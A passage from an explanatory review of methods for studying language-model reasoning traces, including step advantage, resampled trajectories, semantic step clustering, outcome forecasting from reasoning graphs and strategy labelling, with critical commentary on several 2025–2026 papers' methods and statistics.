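V(s) = Σ π(a | s) × Q(s, a)

because every continuation from s must begin with some step. Subtracting V(s) from both sides gives Σ π(a | s) × A(s, a) = 0.

In the earlier example, the model wrote "metal" with probability 0.7 and "gas" with probability 0.3. Answer A followed "metal" 90% of the time and "gas" 20% of the time, so V was 0.69. With A as the target, "metal" has an advantage of +0.21 and "gas" has an advantage of −0.49. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.21 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.

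Advantage compares a step with what the model would usually have done. A necessary step can therefore have an advantage close to zero if the model almost always writes it. For example, if the model writes a calculation 99% of the time, always succeeds with it and always fails without it, the calculation has an advantage of only 0.01.

Comparing the step only with its alternatives would give a score of 1. In general, this score is A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s)). Du and colleagues derived the formula but did not test the measure, because it requires a rule for when two differently worded steps count as the same.

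### Why successful traces seem to make steady progress

Bachmann and colleagues define the potential of a partial chain as the probability of reaching the correct answer from it. This equals V(s) with the correct answer as the target, and also the correct answer's share of p_k. They prove that, among traces that end correctly, the potential never falls on average from one token to the next.

This is consistent with the zero average change because it covers only a selected group of traces. Suppose that A is correct in the same example. Of the traces that end in A, 0.63 / 0.69, or 91%, went through "metal". After the word is chosen, the average potential across all traces that end in A is 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.2, or about 0.84, up from 0.69. Among traces that end in another answer, it falls to about 0.36. The average over all traces is still 0.69.

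Bachmann and colleagues interpret the average rise as evidence accumulating during reasoning. But the rise would also appear if a series of coin tosses decided the answer, because the traces that succeed are the ones whose tosses went well. They also suggest that falls in individual traces contradict the theorem, but the theorem concerns only the average.

The same selection affects self-advantage, because its target is the answer the trace reached. Self-advantage is therefore positive on average over the steps in observed traces, even though the advantage towards any fixed answer averages zero over all possible steps.

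### How rare are consequential steps?

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school questions to the American AIME competition. They collected ten traces per problem from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and counted each block of text between blank lines as a step. Most traces came from runs without the models' thinking mode, which produces much longer chains. They also ran the smallest model in thinking mode on three benchmarks, excluding traces with more than 600 steps. They sampled 50 continuations from each prefix.

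The team calls a step consequential if it changes the chance of the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Comparing 50 continuations before a step with 50 after it is too imprecise to find these steps reliably. In the worst case, this comparison reliably detects only changes of about 28 points or more, and detecting a 10-point change would take around 392 continuations per prefix. The team therefore used PELT to divide each trace into flat segments and pooled the continuations within each one. When they repeated the analysis on separate halves of the data, 97–99% of the consequential steps reappeared, compared with 10–36% for step-by-step comparisons.

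With thinking off, 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential in the main test set and 2.3% in a separate one. With thinking on, about 0.5% were, and much of this difference is because thinking traces are longer. Traces averaged roughly 1.3 consequential steps without thinking and 0.8 with it, though these averages come from different sets of problems. Traces for the hardest problems nearly always contained at least one consequential step, while traces for easier problems often contained none.

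The method will miss some real changes. In simulations it found only about half of the 15-point jumps, and it discards any change that it can't locate at a single step. It also often mistakes gradual changes for sudden ones. When the probability rose evenly over five steps, it attributed the change to one step 81% of the time. Signs of such gradual changes were most common in thinking mode, where they appeared in up to 13% of traces.

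In correct traces without thinking, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the most likely to be consequential. In incorrect traces, the statement of the final answer was the most likely to be, which suggests that the model often came up with a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it.

### What thinking mode changes

Du and colleagues also classified whole traces by how the chance of the correct answer changed during reasoning. They called the chance high when at least 32 of the 50 continuations were correct, enough to be confident that the true probability was above 50%. The share of traces in which the chance was high throughout rose from 24% to 61% when the smallest model used thinking mode, and from 25% to 39% between the smallest and largest models with thinking off. Nearly all of the increase was matched by a fall in traces in which the chance was never high, and recoveries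 partway through contributed little.

The data don't fully support their conclusion that thinking and scale help mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. The value at the start is calculated from continuations in which the model still does all its reasoning, so a high value means that the model can reliably work out the answer, but it may still need every line of the working. A researcher would have to make the model answer immediately to find out whether it already had the answer.

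The wrong answer was already likely at the start in only 1–3% of incorrect traces without thinking and 12.4% with it. With thinking, the chance of the wrong answer grew gradually in 59% of incorrect traces and rose in one large jump in 24%. Without thinking, large jumps were slightly more common than gradual growth.

The same caution about starting values applies to a test with 100 real-life moral disputes. When the prompt mentioned that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, the share of traces with a consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The model gave the expert's answer 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the remark. If an answer is already close to certain, no step can make it much more likely.

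### Can a reader spot the important steps?

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so it would help if another model could find the consequential steps by reading the trace. Du and colleagues gave four Qwen models the question, the correct answer and the full trace, and asked them to estimate the advantage of each step.

They scored the judges by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a judge ranks the consequential steps above the others. A random ranking scores about 0.02, because about 2% of the steps are consequential. A perfect ranking would score 1, but the labels are noisy estimates, so the team looked for a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling. They ranked the steps using half of the continuations and scored that ranking against labels from the other half, which gave about 0.6.

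The best judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065 on the main test set, about one-ninth of the ceiling. On the separate test set, it scored about one-sixth of the ceiling. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge performed close to chance, even though the same model had written the traces.

Training models specifically for the task helped much more with incorrect traces than with correct ones. The trained models scored 0.28–0.30 on incorrect traces, about half the ceiling, and 0.065–0.10 on correct ones. One reason may be that the consequential step in an incorrect trace is often the final answer, which is easy to recognise.

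These results suggest that picking out key steps by reading a trace is unreliable. This fits the definition of advantage, because a judge has to know what else the model might have written, and the trace contains only what it wrote. The text may still contain the necessary information. All the judges were Qwen models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the untrained ones improved with size, so the strongest current models might do considerably better.

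### The shape of correct solutions

Bachmann and colleagues measured how often the potential rises and falls within correct traces. They used AIME 2024 problems that each model solved only some of the time, cut each trace into 20 chunks, and sampled 128 continuations from each point. Their summary counts four patterns:

| Model | Fall of 30 points | Rise of 40 points in one chunk | Below 5% until almost the end | No fall above 10 points between chunks |
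|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 62% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 46% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 37% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 41% | 55% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 18% | 36% | 0% | 36% |

Large rises in potential were common in every model, so a few passages often account for much of the difficulty. These may not be the passages a person would find hard. In a problem about a morning walk, one small model set up and solved the equations for the walking speed with only a small gain in potential. The harder part for the model was substituting the speed to find the time spent in a coffee shop, which is much easier for a person.

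Bachmann and colleagues report that reasoning models have more large falls, which they link to overthinking. The table only weakly supports this. Both Llama models, which are not reasoning models, had more large falls than Qwen3-32B, and the difference between model families is at least as large as the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The last column also makes the traces look more irregular than they are. Even if the potential stayed at 50%, sampling noise alone would produce at least one fall of more than 10 points in about two-thirds of traces.

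Most of the traces that stay below 5% until almost the end are probably lucky guesses. They matter for pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, because a single lucky guess counts as a success. Such traces were much rarer on an easier set of mathematics problems, at 0.9–1.8%.

Partial chains can also help a different model. When Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the first 20% of a stronger model's solution, the weaker models solved problems they had previously failed to solve. This worked even across model families, with Qwen3-0.6B continuing chains from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Much of the benefit of those opening passages must therefore come from content that another model can use.

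### Does a stable answer mean a correct one?

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) estimates how reliable an answer is by cutting each trace at a fixed fraction of its length and generating a new continuation. It gives more weight to traces whose original answer reappears. Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones. The test takes only one extra, shortened run per trace, far fewer than a full trajectory needs.

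The difference tends to hold, but not for every question. Bachmann and colleagues found that wrong answers can be as stable as correct ones, because models sometimes settle on them early. Like a majority vote, the test can't catch a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

### Landscape of Thoughts

Following many traces at once calls for a cheaper measurement. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, work with multiple-choice questions and never resample. After each step, they calculate how probable the model finds the text of each option as the next thing to write. They convert this into a distance:

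d(s, c) = p(c | s)^(−1/|c|)

where c is the option and |c| is its length in tokens. A two-token option with a probability of 25% has a distance of 2, and one with a probability of 1% has a distance of 10. Each partial trace becomes a list with one distance per option, scaled to add up to 1. They put the correct option first in every list so that they can combine questions, then use an algorithm called t-SNE to draw the lists as points on a map. The algorithm keeps similar lists close together, but large distances on the map mean little.

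On 50 algebra questions, larger models approached the correct answer faster. Wrong traces often settled near a wrong option early, in one case 20–40% of the way through, while correct traces approached the right option mainly in the last fifth. But the same study found that the leading option partway through a wrong trace was less likely to match the final answer than in a correct trace. These findings are hard to reconcile, and with only 50 questions, the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

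Their measure of uncertainty is also misleading because it is the entropy of the distances instead of the probabilities. With five options, a model that is certain of one has a scaled distance near zero for that option and roughly equal distances for the other four, which gives 86% of the maximum entropy. A model that has ruled out one option but can't choose between the other four can have an entropy near zero.

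Zhou and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the distances to predict which traces were correct, and used its predictions to weight the traces' votes. With up to 50 traces per question on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, weighted voting passed 65% accuracy while plain voting levelled off at around 30%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so much of the gain reflects how badly plain voting did. Classifiers trained on one dataset or model helped with some others but not all.

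### Different reasoning behind the same answers

All these methods track answers, so they can miss large differences in reasoning. Suppose a model solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by factoring in one trace, with the quadratic formula in another, and by trying whole numbers in a third. If the model almost never makes a mistake, the answer distribution stays close to 100% for "2 and 3" throughout all three traces and every step has an advantage near zero, so the trajectories are nearly identical. Conversely, two traces that solve the equation the same way can have very different trajectories if one contains an arithmetic slip.

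Sampling more continuations makes the trajectories more precise but does not reveal the different methods, because the analysis keeps only the answer from each continuation. To list the methods, a researcher has to compare the text of the steps.

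## A thousand traces on short puzzles: grouping steps by meaning

Traces for the same prompt often make the same points in different words. In one collection, a model wrote "2 divides product: yes", "So product divisible by 2" and "That's divisible by 2 obviously". In January 2026, Riya Tyagi, Daria Ivanova, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda described a way to find such repetitions automatically. They sampled 1,000 traces from one model on one prompt, called the collection a "global chain of thought", and grouped the steps that mean the same thing.

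Their method, semantic step clustering, turns the collection of traces into a reasoning graph. Each node is a cluster of equivalent steps, each link joins two steps that came one after the other in some trace, and a whole trace is a path that ends at an answer. For this exploratory work, the team mainly used mathematics problems and puzzles because they expected the clearest patterns there.

### Cutting and merging

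A single sentence can contain several ideas, such as a restatement of the question followed by a calculation, so the team wrote rules by hand to cut the text into smaller chunks. A chunk might be a factual claim, a single algebraic manipulation, a check of a condition or a proposed answer. Cutting by sentence worked nearly as well in the team's main test.

The team then computed an embedding for each chunk and grouped the chunks by agglomerative clustering. Each chunk starts in its own cluster. The similarity of two clusters is the cosine similarity of their least similar pair of chunks, one from each cluster. The procedure repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters and stops when any further merger would put two chunks with a similarity below 0.75 in the same cluster. The team tuned this threshold by hand.

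The rule is deliberately strict, so it leaves some paraphrases in separate clusters. In a second stage, the team took every pair of clusters with an average similarity above 0.75, showed a few chunks from each to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked whether the two should merge. Each "yes" became a link between the clusters. The team then chose which clusters to combine using Leiden community detection, an algorithm that looks for groups with many links among their members. A group needed at least half of its possible links to be merged. For example, five clusters form ten pairs, so they needed at least five links.

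The judge can merge clusters but never split one. Chunks that differ only in a number or the word "not" may well be more than 0.75 similar, and if the first stage groups "so the answer is 2" with "so the answer is 3", they stay together. Paraphrases stay in separate clusters if the average similarity between those clusters is below 0.75, because the judge never compares them.

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) clusters steps more loosely at first, merging clusters when the average similarity between their members is at least 0.55. A language model then checks whether the steps in each cluster are equivalent. This check can catch a step that was grouped with its negation, but the looser clustering also produces more bad clusters to catch.

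### Semantic drift

Before adopting the strict merging rule, the team merged any two chunks that were similar enough and any two clusters that GPT-4o-mini matched. Some clusters ended up containing completely unrelated ideas. The team calls this semantic drift and compares it to a word ladder, a puzzle in which a player turns "cold" into "warm" by changing one letter at a time.

A cosine similarity of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees. Suppose that four chunks are spaced 40 degrees apart along an arc. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.77, so the first version would put all four in one cluster. But the first and third chunks are 80 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.17, and the first and fourth are 120 degrees apart, with a similarity of −0.5. The strict rule would make two clusters of two.

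More traces make drift worse under the old rule, because a larger collection is more likely to contain intermediate wording that connects two different ideas. The Leiden stage guards against the same problem among clusters. If the judge matches only the neighbours in a chain of five clusters, the chain has four of its ten possible links and fails the test. The team also tried requiring the judge to approve every pair in a group, but found this too strict.

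### How much smaller, and how much clearer?

Across the six test puzzles, the traces averaged 316 tokens and 33 nodes. The graphs averaged 28.78 kilobytes, 35 times smaller than the original text. Tyagi and colleagues take this as a sign that the traces contain a lot of repetition.

The figures of 316 tokens and 33 nodes for a trace are weak evidence of repetition. They work out to about ten tokens per node, roughly a short sentence, and cutting the text into chunks would give a similar figure even if the method never merged anything. The number of different clusters in the whole collection would be a better measure.

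The 35-fold reduction also needs care, because the 28.78-kilobyte file probably holds the clusters and links but not the path of each trace, which the team's forecasts depend on. A thousand traces with 33 nodes each make 33,000 visits, so the file has room for only about 7 bits per visit. That is just enough to number 128 clusters, with no space left for their text.

The graphs are also hard to read. One of them shows 100 traces on this puzzle: every brother has twice as many sisters as brothers, and every sister has one fewer brother than sisters, so how many siblings are there? The correct answer is 10 (four brothers and six sisters). The most common wrong answer is 7, which results from counting a sister as one of her own sisters. Even with each trace in its own colour, the drawing is a tangle with no obvious split between the two answers.

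Another graph shows 150 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the instruction "Ignore this instruction and explain why." According to GPT-4o-mini, the model wrote in about half of them that someone might be testing it. The team offers these graphs as background, not evidence. The team's second method uses whole strategies as nodes, which gives cleaner graphs.

The researchers read through individual clusters and found that most made sense and a few did not. But they point out that the procedure would turn any set of texts into a graph, so sensible clusters alone don't show that the graph captures anything important about the reasoning.

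### Forecasting how a trace will end

The team mainly tested whether the clusters help predict the outcome of an unfinished trace. For each puzzle, they took about 100 prefixes by picking a stored trace at random and cutting it at a random chunk. They then had the model write 150 continuations from each prefix and recorded the share that were correct. This share has a standard error of at most 4 percentage points, so it is a fairly precise target. Measuring it takes a lot of compute, since each puzzle requires about 15,000 continuations.

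The team used one AIME problem to develop the forecasting method and six other problems to test it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b wrote the traces for every problem except one that was too hard for it. That problem describes a bagel lying flat on a table, cut in half vertically, and asks how many holes the two pieces have (the answer is none). For that problem, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which predates the Claude versions that reject a prefix from the user.

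Another puzzle asks how many of seven 3 × 1 × 1 waffles a person must eat so that the rest fit into a 2 × 2 × 4 box. Five waffles would fit by volume, which suggests eating two. But each waffle fits only along the box's longest side, so the box holds four, and the correct answer is three.

To make a forecast, the method first converts the prefix into a sequence of nodes. It then looks for stored traces that went through similar sequences. If the prefix has L nodes, a window of L nodes slides along each stored trace. At each position, the method finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of nodes that occur in both the prefix and the window in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score of a stored trace r is

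S(r) = max Σ (1 − H(v))

where the sum runs over the nodes v in the common subsequence and the maximum is over all positions of the window. H(v) is the entropy of the split between right and wrong answers among the traces that pass through v, measured in bits so that its maximum is 1. Nodes that say little about the outcome therefore add little to the score.

Suppose that a prefix of the waffle puzzle passes through these three nodes:

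| Node | Correct traces among those that visit it | H(v) | Weight, 1 − H(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: restates the puzzle | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B: compares volumes | 25% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| C: notices that waffles fit only lengthwise | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Suppose also that there are only three stored traces. The first gives the right answer and contains A, B and C, so its score is 0 + 0.19 + 0.53 = 0.72. The second begins with two unrelated steps, continues with B and C, and gives the right answer. This trace also scores 0.72 when the window reaches B and C. The third contains A and B, then concludes that five waffles fit and gives the wrong answer. Its score is 0.19.

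The forecast is the average outcome of the best-matching traces, weighted by their scores. Here it is (0.72 + 0.72) / (0.72 + 0.72 + 0.19), or 88%. Without the weights, it would be 67%. The real method uses the 20 highest-scoring traces out of 1,000.

The weights can be high for steps that don't separate good traces from bad ones. If a model solves a puzzle 90% of the time, a step that appears in every trace has a weight of 0.53. Comparing the outcomes at a node with the overall accuracy, for example by KL divergence, would give that step a weight of zero. The weights are also unreliable for rarely visited nodes. A node that only one trace visits always has zero entropy and so gets the maximum weight. If three traces visit a node whose true accuracy is 50%, their outcomes all match a quarter of the time, which also gives the node the maximum weight.

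### Results against simpler forecasts

Tyagi and colleagues compared their method with five others and with a constant guess of 50%. They measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and the true share. This gives large misses extra weight, so errors of 10 and 50 points produce a combined error of 36 points, compared with a simple average of 30.

| Forecast | Information used | Average error compared with always guessing 50% |
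|---|---|---|
| Graph | The nodes visited by 1,000 traces | Lower |
| Gemini 3 Pro with examples | The prefix and 20 full traces | Lower |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | The puzzle and the prefix | Higher |
| Whole-text similarity | One embedding for the prefix and one per trace | Higher |
| Sentence similarity | Embeddings of each sentence | Higher |
| Chunk similarity | Embeddings of each chunk | Higher |

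The graph had the lowest average error, but Gemini with 20 traces was close, and a small difference across only six puzzles is weak evidence that the graph is better. The team acknowledges that no method did very well. For comparison, sampling 20 fresh continuations from the prefix would give a standard error of at most 11 points.

A constant guess of 50% is a weak baseline. A better one would be the model's overall accuracy on the puzzle, which can be computed from the stored traces. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and every prefix has already settled the outcome. Always guessing 50% would then give an error of 50 points, while always guessing 80% would give 40 without looking at the prefix. Tyagi and colleagues do not report this comparison. It might have made little difference for these puzzles, since the three similarity methods mostly gave forecasts between 30% and 50%, which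 is what loosely matched traces would produce if overall accuracy was in that range.

The graph did best on the prefixes that were easiest to forecast, those where at least 90% of continuations had the same outcome. On these, it was about as accurate as Gemini with examples, and the similarity methods did very poorly. When the less common outcome made up 10–30% of continuations, all the methods performed similarly. When it made up 30–50%, the graph beat both versions of Gemini but lost to all three similarity methods.

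This result is disappointing for the graph, which the team designed to be most useful when a prefix could still lead to either outcome. The similarity methods did better on these prefixes only because their usual forecasts happened to be close to the truth. A constant guess of 50% is never more than 20 points off for such prefixes.

### Do the clusters deserve the credit?

The team concludes from the failure of the similarity methods that clustering is crucial to the forecast. But those methods also lack the entropy weights, which draw on the outcomes of all 1,000 traces. The similarity methods weight each matched trace only by its similarity to the prefix, and the 20 most similar traces may be almost equally similar to it. A fairer comparison would be between the similarity methods and the graph method without its entropy weights.

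The team tested that version in ablations that each changed one part of the method. The forecasts got considerably worse when the team ignored entropy, gave the 20 traces equal weight, or compared the prefix only with the start of each stored trace. The last result suggests that the model reaches the same steps at different points in different traces. Three other changes had little effect: using sentences instead of chunks, banning gaps in the common subsequence, and averaging over all 1,000 traces instead of the best 20.

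The comparison with Gemini also has problems. The instructions named the correct answer when Gemini received 20 traces but not when it received none, so the improvement may come partly from knowing the answer. But the instructions also told Gemini not to calculate a forecast from the outcomes of the 20 traces, which would have given it a rough idea of the model's overall accuracy. For the bagel puzzle, the team also gave Gemini all 1,000 traces, which cost about $280, and its error rose slightly. They suspect that Gemini searched for keywords that were too general or too specific.

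Tyagi and colleagues mainly emphasize that their graph matched Gemini with a representation 35 times smaller than the original traces. But 20 traces out of 1,000 is a larger reduction, 50-fold. The graph's performance is still respectable, because Gemini is far better at interpreting text than a matching formula, though the comparison doesn't show that clustering is an especially efficient way to compress the traces.

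### Was the answer already in the data?

The prefixes came from the same 1,000 traces that the team used to build the graph. Unless the team removed each prefix's source trace before forecasting, the method could look up how that trace ended. The team describes scoring every stored trace and doesn't mention removing any. In the bagel test with all 1,000 traces, Gemini reported finding a stored trace that contained the exact text of the prefix, so the source trace had apparently not been removed.

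The source trace matches every node of its own prefix, so no other trace can score higher, and its share of the forecast is at least 5%. If the other 19 traces score half as much on average, its share is 9.5%. In the waffle example, which has only three stored traces, if the first were the source, removing it would lower the forecast from 88% to 79%.

This could favour the graph over the other methods. Rare nodes add to the source trace's score but seldom to any other trace's, so the source trace can get a large weight. The similarity methods would give it about the same weight as the other 19 traces, and a random set of 20 traces for Gemini would include it only 2% of the time.

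One ablation suggests that the effect was small. When the team averaged over all 1,000 traces, the source trace would normally have made up well under 1% of the total, yet the forecasts were only slightly worse. The scores therefore seem to carry some real information about how a trace will end. Recalculating the entropies of the source trace's nodes without that trace would settle the question, and it would require no new sampling.

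A more basic limitation is that the forecast never uses the links in the graph. It finds the stored traces with the most similar lists of node labels and averages their outcomes. The test therefore supports the idea that the clusters group steps usefully, but it doesn't show whether the links between them are a good model of the reasoning.

### Merging steps or merging prefixes

A forecast that did use the links could start from the last node of the prefix and follow each link as often as the stored traces did. But merging single steps can lose what a trace concluded earlier. Suppose that 60 of 100 traces on the waffle puzzle find that four waffles fit, which is the right answer, and 40 find that five fit. All of them then write "let me double-check" before giving the answer they had found. The double-checks mean the same thing, so they become one node. From that node, the links lead to the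 right answer 60% of the time, even for a trace that has just concluded that five waffles fit. The graph therefore also contains a path that no trace took, from "five fit" through the double-check to the right answer.

The alternative is to merge two traces at a given step only if everything up to that step is equivalent. The double-check then becomes two nodes, one for each conclusion, which preserves the history. But the graph can grow very quickly. With a choice of two steps at each of ten positions, merging single steps requires at most 20 nodes, while merging whole prefixes requires up to 2,046. A thousand traces would average about one for each of the 1,024 complete sequences, too few to estimate how likely each sequence is.

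Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, merge prefixes more loosely. They sample 8 to 32 traces per question and cut them into steps at line breaks, bullet points and similar markers, giving about 4 to 10 steps for a grade-school mathematics problem. They represent each prefix by the average of its step embeddings, and treat two prefixes as the same if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold between 0.85 and 0.90. Traces with similar beginnings then share their first few nodes and branch later. They describe the usual result as a shallow graph without loops. They call the values in their results summary "simulated", so the paper is useful here for its method, not its findings.

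Averaging step embeddings makes longer prefixes harder to tell apart, because each new step changes the average less. If the step embeddings are orthogonal and have equal length, the similarity between a prefix of t steps and the same prefix with one more step is √(t/(t + 1)). This is 0.71 for t = 1, 0.87 for t = 3 and 0.91 for t = 5. At a threshold of 0.85, the fourth step would not create a new node even if it were orthogonal to the first three. Real steps in one solution resemble each other, so this would happen even sooner. If applied literally, the rule merges the longer prefix with the shorter one it extends, which creates a loop in the graph.

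Comparing only prefixes with the same number of steps would prevent the loops, but long prefixes could still merge too easily. Under the same assumptions, two seven-step prefixes that differ in one step have a similarity of 6/7, or about 0.86, so a trace that makes a decisive mistake in its seventh step could share a node with one that does not. The average also does not depend on the order of steps, so a calculation followed by a check would match a check followed by a calculation. Embedding the whole prefix as one text may not fix these problems either, because whole-text similarity did badly in the forecasting test and embeddings have failed on longer blocks of text elsewhere.

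Parulekar and colleagues merge equivalent steps but keep the links to a step separate when the reasons for it differ. A language model first reads each trace and identifies which earlier steps support each later one. Two traces that reach the same conclusion share one node for it. Their links to that node merge if the premises are the same; otherwise, the node has two separate sets of links. In the waffle example, the double-check would have one link from "four fit" and another from "five fit".

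Each step also has a weight between 0 and 1. The weight of a fact with no premises is the share of traces that state it. The weight of any other step is the share of traces that state it, multiplied by the average weight of its best-supported set of premises. For example, if 8 of 12 traces state a conclusion, some may derive it from a fact that 9 traces state, and others from a fact that only 7 state. The formula uses the fact that 9 traces state, so the conclusion's weight is 8/12 × 9/12 = 0.5.

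The weight does not depend on how many traces used that route. If only one of the eight traces derived the conclusion from the more common fact and the other seven derived it from the less common one, the weight would still be 0.5. This fits poorly with the stated aim of favouring steps that different traces justify in the same way.

Choosing the answer with the highest weight was barely more accurate than taking a majority vote on the same traces. On seven sets of questions in law, science, medicine and other fields, with 12 traces per question from four small open-weight models, it was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the vote. It corrected a wrong vote in 110 cases and overturned a correct one in 91, a difference that chance could easily produce. It also used about four times as many tokens.

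The graph was more useful to human readers. Eighteen participants had to find the central step behind the majority answer and the step at which two answers diverged. With vote tallies, they were right 82% of the time and took a median of 5.1 minutes per question. With the best-supported part of the graph for each answer, they were equally accurate but took a median of 3.4 minutes. These readers saw two selected lines of reasoning from 12 traces, which are much easier to follow than a drawing of every path at once.

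## Sorting traces by solution strategy

Algorithmic step clustering, Tyagi and colleagues' second technique, uses whole strategies as nodes. This suits people who ask how a model solved a problem, since they usually want the name of a method rather than a list of every step.

The team first asked a language model to label the strategies in each trace directly, but the labels were unreliable. Matching keywords worked better:

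1. Sample 1,000 traces for one prompt.
2. Give about 100 of them to a strong model, such as Gemini 3, and ask it to list the main strategies, with keywords that are unique to each.
3. Search all 1,000 traces for the keywords. A match marks the start of a strategy, which continues until a keyword for a different one appears.
4. Require each strategy to last at least a couple of sentences, to avoid false switches.
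5. Record the sequence of strategies in each trace, and draw a graph whose links show how often one strategy follows another.

The strong model can only list strategies that appear in its 100 traces. A strategy that appears in 1% of traces has a 37% chance of being absent from those 100, even though about ten of the full 1,000 would use it. The keyword search would then give those ten traces the wrong label or none.

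### Two ways to count bits

In the team's clearest example, a problem it calls "hex", the model must work out how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in base 2. The model mainly used two strategies across its traces.

In the digit method, each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits give 20 bits. The first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 20 − 1 = 19.

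The decimal method converts the number first:

6 × (16⁴ + 16³ + 16² + 16 + 1) = 6 × 69,905 = 419,430

A number has n bits if it is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ and less than 2ⁿ. Since 2¹⁸ is 262,144 and 2¹⁹ is 524,288, the answer is again 19.

Suppose that the keywords are "four bits" and "leading zero" for the digit method, and "decimal" and "419430" for the decimal method. The search would label a short trace like this:

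| Text of the trace | Keyword | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Each digit is four bits, so that makes 20. | four bits | Digit |
| The first digit is 6, or 0110. | none | Digit |
| Without the leading zero, 19. | leading zero | Digit |
| Let me check: the number is 419430. | 419430 | Decimal |
| That is between 262144 and 524288. | none | Decimal |
| So 19 is right. | none | Decimal |

The whole trace becomes "digit, decimal", with one switch. Many real traces switched repeatedly. One alternated between the two methods four times, and another pattern had six switches. The team attributes this to models often returning to a strategy to check their work, which is plausible for a problem with two quick and independent solutions.

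Some of these switches may not be real, because a keyword shows only that the model mentioned a method. For example, the model may write "I could convert this to decimal, but there is no need," which contains a keyword for the method it rejects. The minimum length helps only if the text soon returns to keywords for the other method. A model can also use a method without writing any of its keywords, so the keywords may miss some real switches.

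### Checks on problems with a known structure

To test the technique, the team wrote prompts for which it could predict the shape of the graph. In "debugging", the model plays an engineer investigating why an application doesn't save user reports. The prompt offers two hypotheses and two next steps for each:

- A: the fault is in the request sent by the user's browser. The next step is to check the browser's network console (C) or send a test request directly (D).
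- B: the fault is in the database write. The next step is to read the server logs (E) or examine how the software transforms the data (F).

The model has to choose one hypothesis and give a path such as "A->C". The resulting graph had the expected tree shape, with no links between the next steps for A and those for B. It also had links from later steps back to the hypotheses. The team interprets these links as the model returning to the opposite hypothesis before it commits, but the team's examples, from C and D back to A, stay on the same branch.

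In the "minimum-square" problem, the solver must find the smallest value of x² + y² when x + y = 10. Several methods show that x and y must be equal, which gives 5² + 5² = 50. With calculus, the solver substitutes y = 10 − x and sets the derivative, 4x − 20, to zero. Completing the square gives 2(x − 5)² + 50, which is smallest at x = 5. The inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM) gives xy ≤ 25, so x² + y² = 100 − 2xy is at least 50.

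As expected, several starting strategies in the graph led to one shared step. The graph also had a strong link from that step back to AM–GM, which the team takes as a sign that gpt-oss-20b tends to use this method to check its answer. But equality holds in AM–GM exactly when x = y, so any explanation of AM–GM is likely to mention x = y nearby. The link may partly reflect this overlap in wording.

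These checks show that the technique can recover an obvious structure, but they are weak evidence that it would find an unknown one, because the team built the structure into the prompts. "Debugging" is an especially easy test because its prompt names the strategies and states which steps belong together. A model that only repeated the prompt's wording would produce much the same tree. Comparing the keyword labels with labels assigned by people would be a more direct test, but the team reports no such comparison.

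### Comparing two models

The team also compared gpt-oss-20b with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, on a problem called "cubes": given a + b = 7 and ab = 10, find a³ + b³. One solution uses an identity:

a³ + b³ = (a + b)³ − 3ab(a + b) = 343 − 210 = 133

In another trace, the model computes a and b as the roots of t² − 7t + 10 = 0, which are 2 and 5, and adds their cubes, 8 and 125.

Many of gpt-oss-20b's traces reached the final arithmetic and then went back to an earlier strategy to check it. Claude's traces often switched between two other strategies and never used the quadratic equation.

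A comparison of final answers would miss this difference. But "never" here only means that the search didn't find the keywords for the quadratic. If the keywords came mostly from gpt-oss-20b's traces, they might not match how Claude describes the same idea. Claude could also have spotted that 2 and 5 fit both conditions without mentioning an equation. One problem isn't enough to establish a general difference between the models.

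### Asking a judge to group the traces

A language-model judge can recognise a method without relying on fixed keywords. Huang, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) used one in *FlowBalance* to compare three models, each trained differently. They collected 16 traces per model for each of 30 AIME problems, 1,440 in total.

The judge, GPT-5.5, first read each full trace and summarised its strategy, central mathematical representation and main tools. Its instructions were to describe the attempted solution without repairing mistakes. It then received the 16 summaries for one problem and one model, in random order, and put each into exactly one group. It didn't see which model had written the traces or which answers were correct.

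Under the instructions, two traces follow different strategies if they use different mathematical objects or tools, such as coordinate geometry instead of a classical geometric argument. Differences in notation, wording, length, arithmetic detail or the order of equivalent calculations don't count.

A judge seems to group solutions more consistently when it reads summaries instead of full solutions. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested whether a judge still groups solutions the same way when it sees only some of them. It measured consistency with the Rand index, the share of pairs that two groupings treat alike, either by putting both solutions together or by keeping them apart. The index averaged about 88% when the judge saw only keywords for the main techniques, and full solutions gave less stable groups. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since two unrelated groupings that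 each keep 90% of pairs apart would still agree on 82%.

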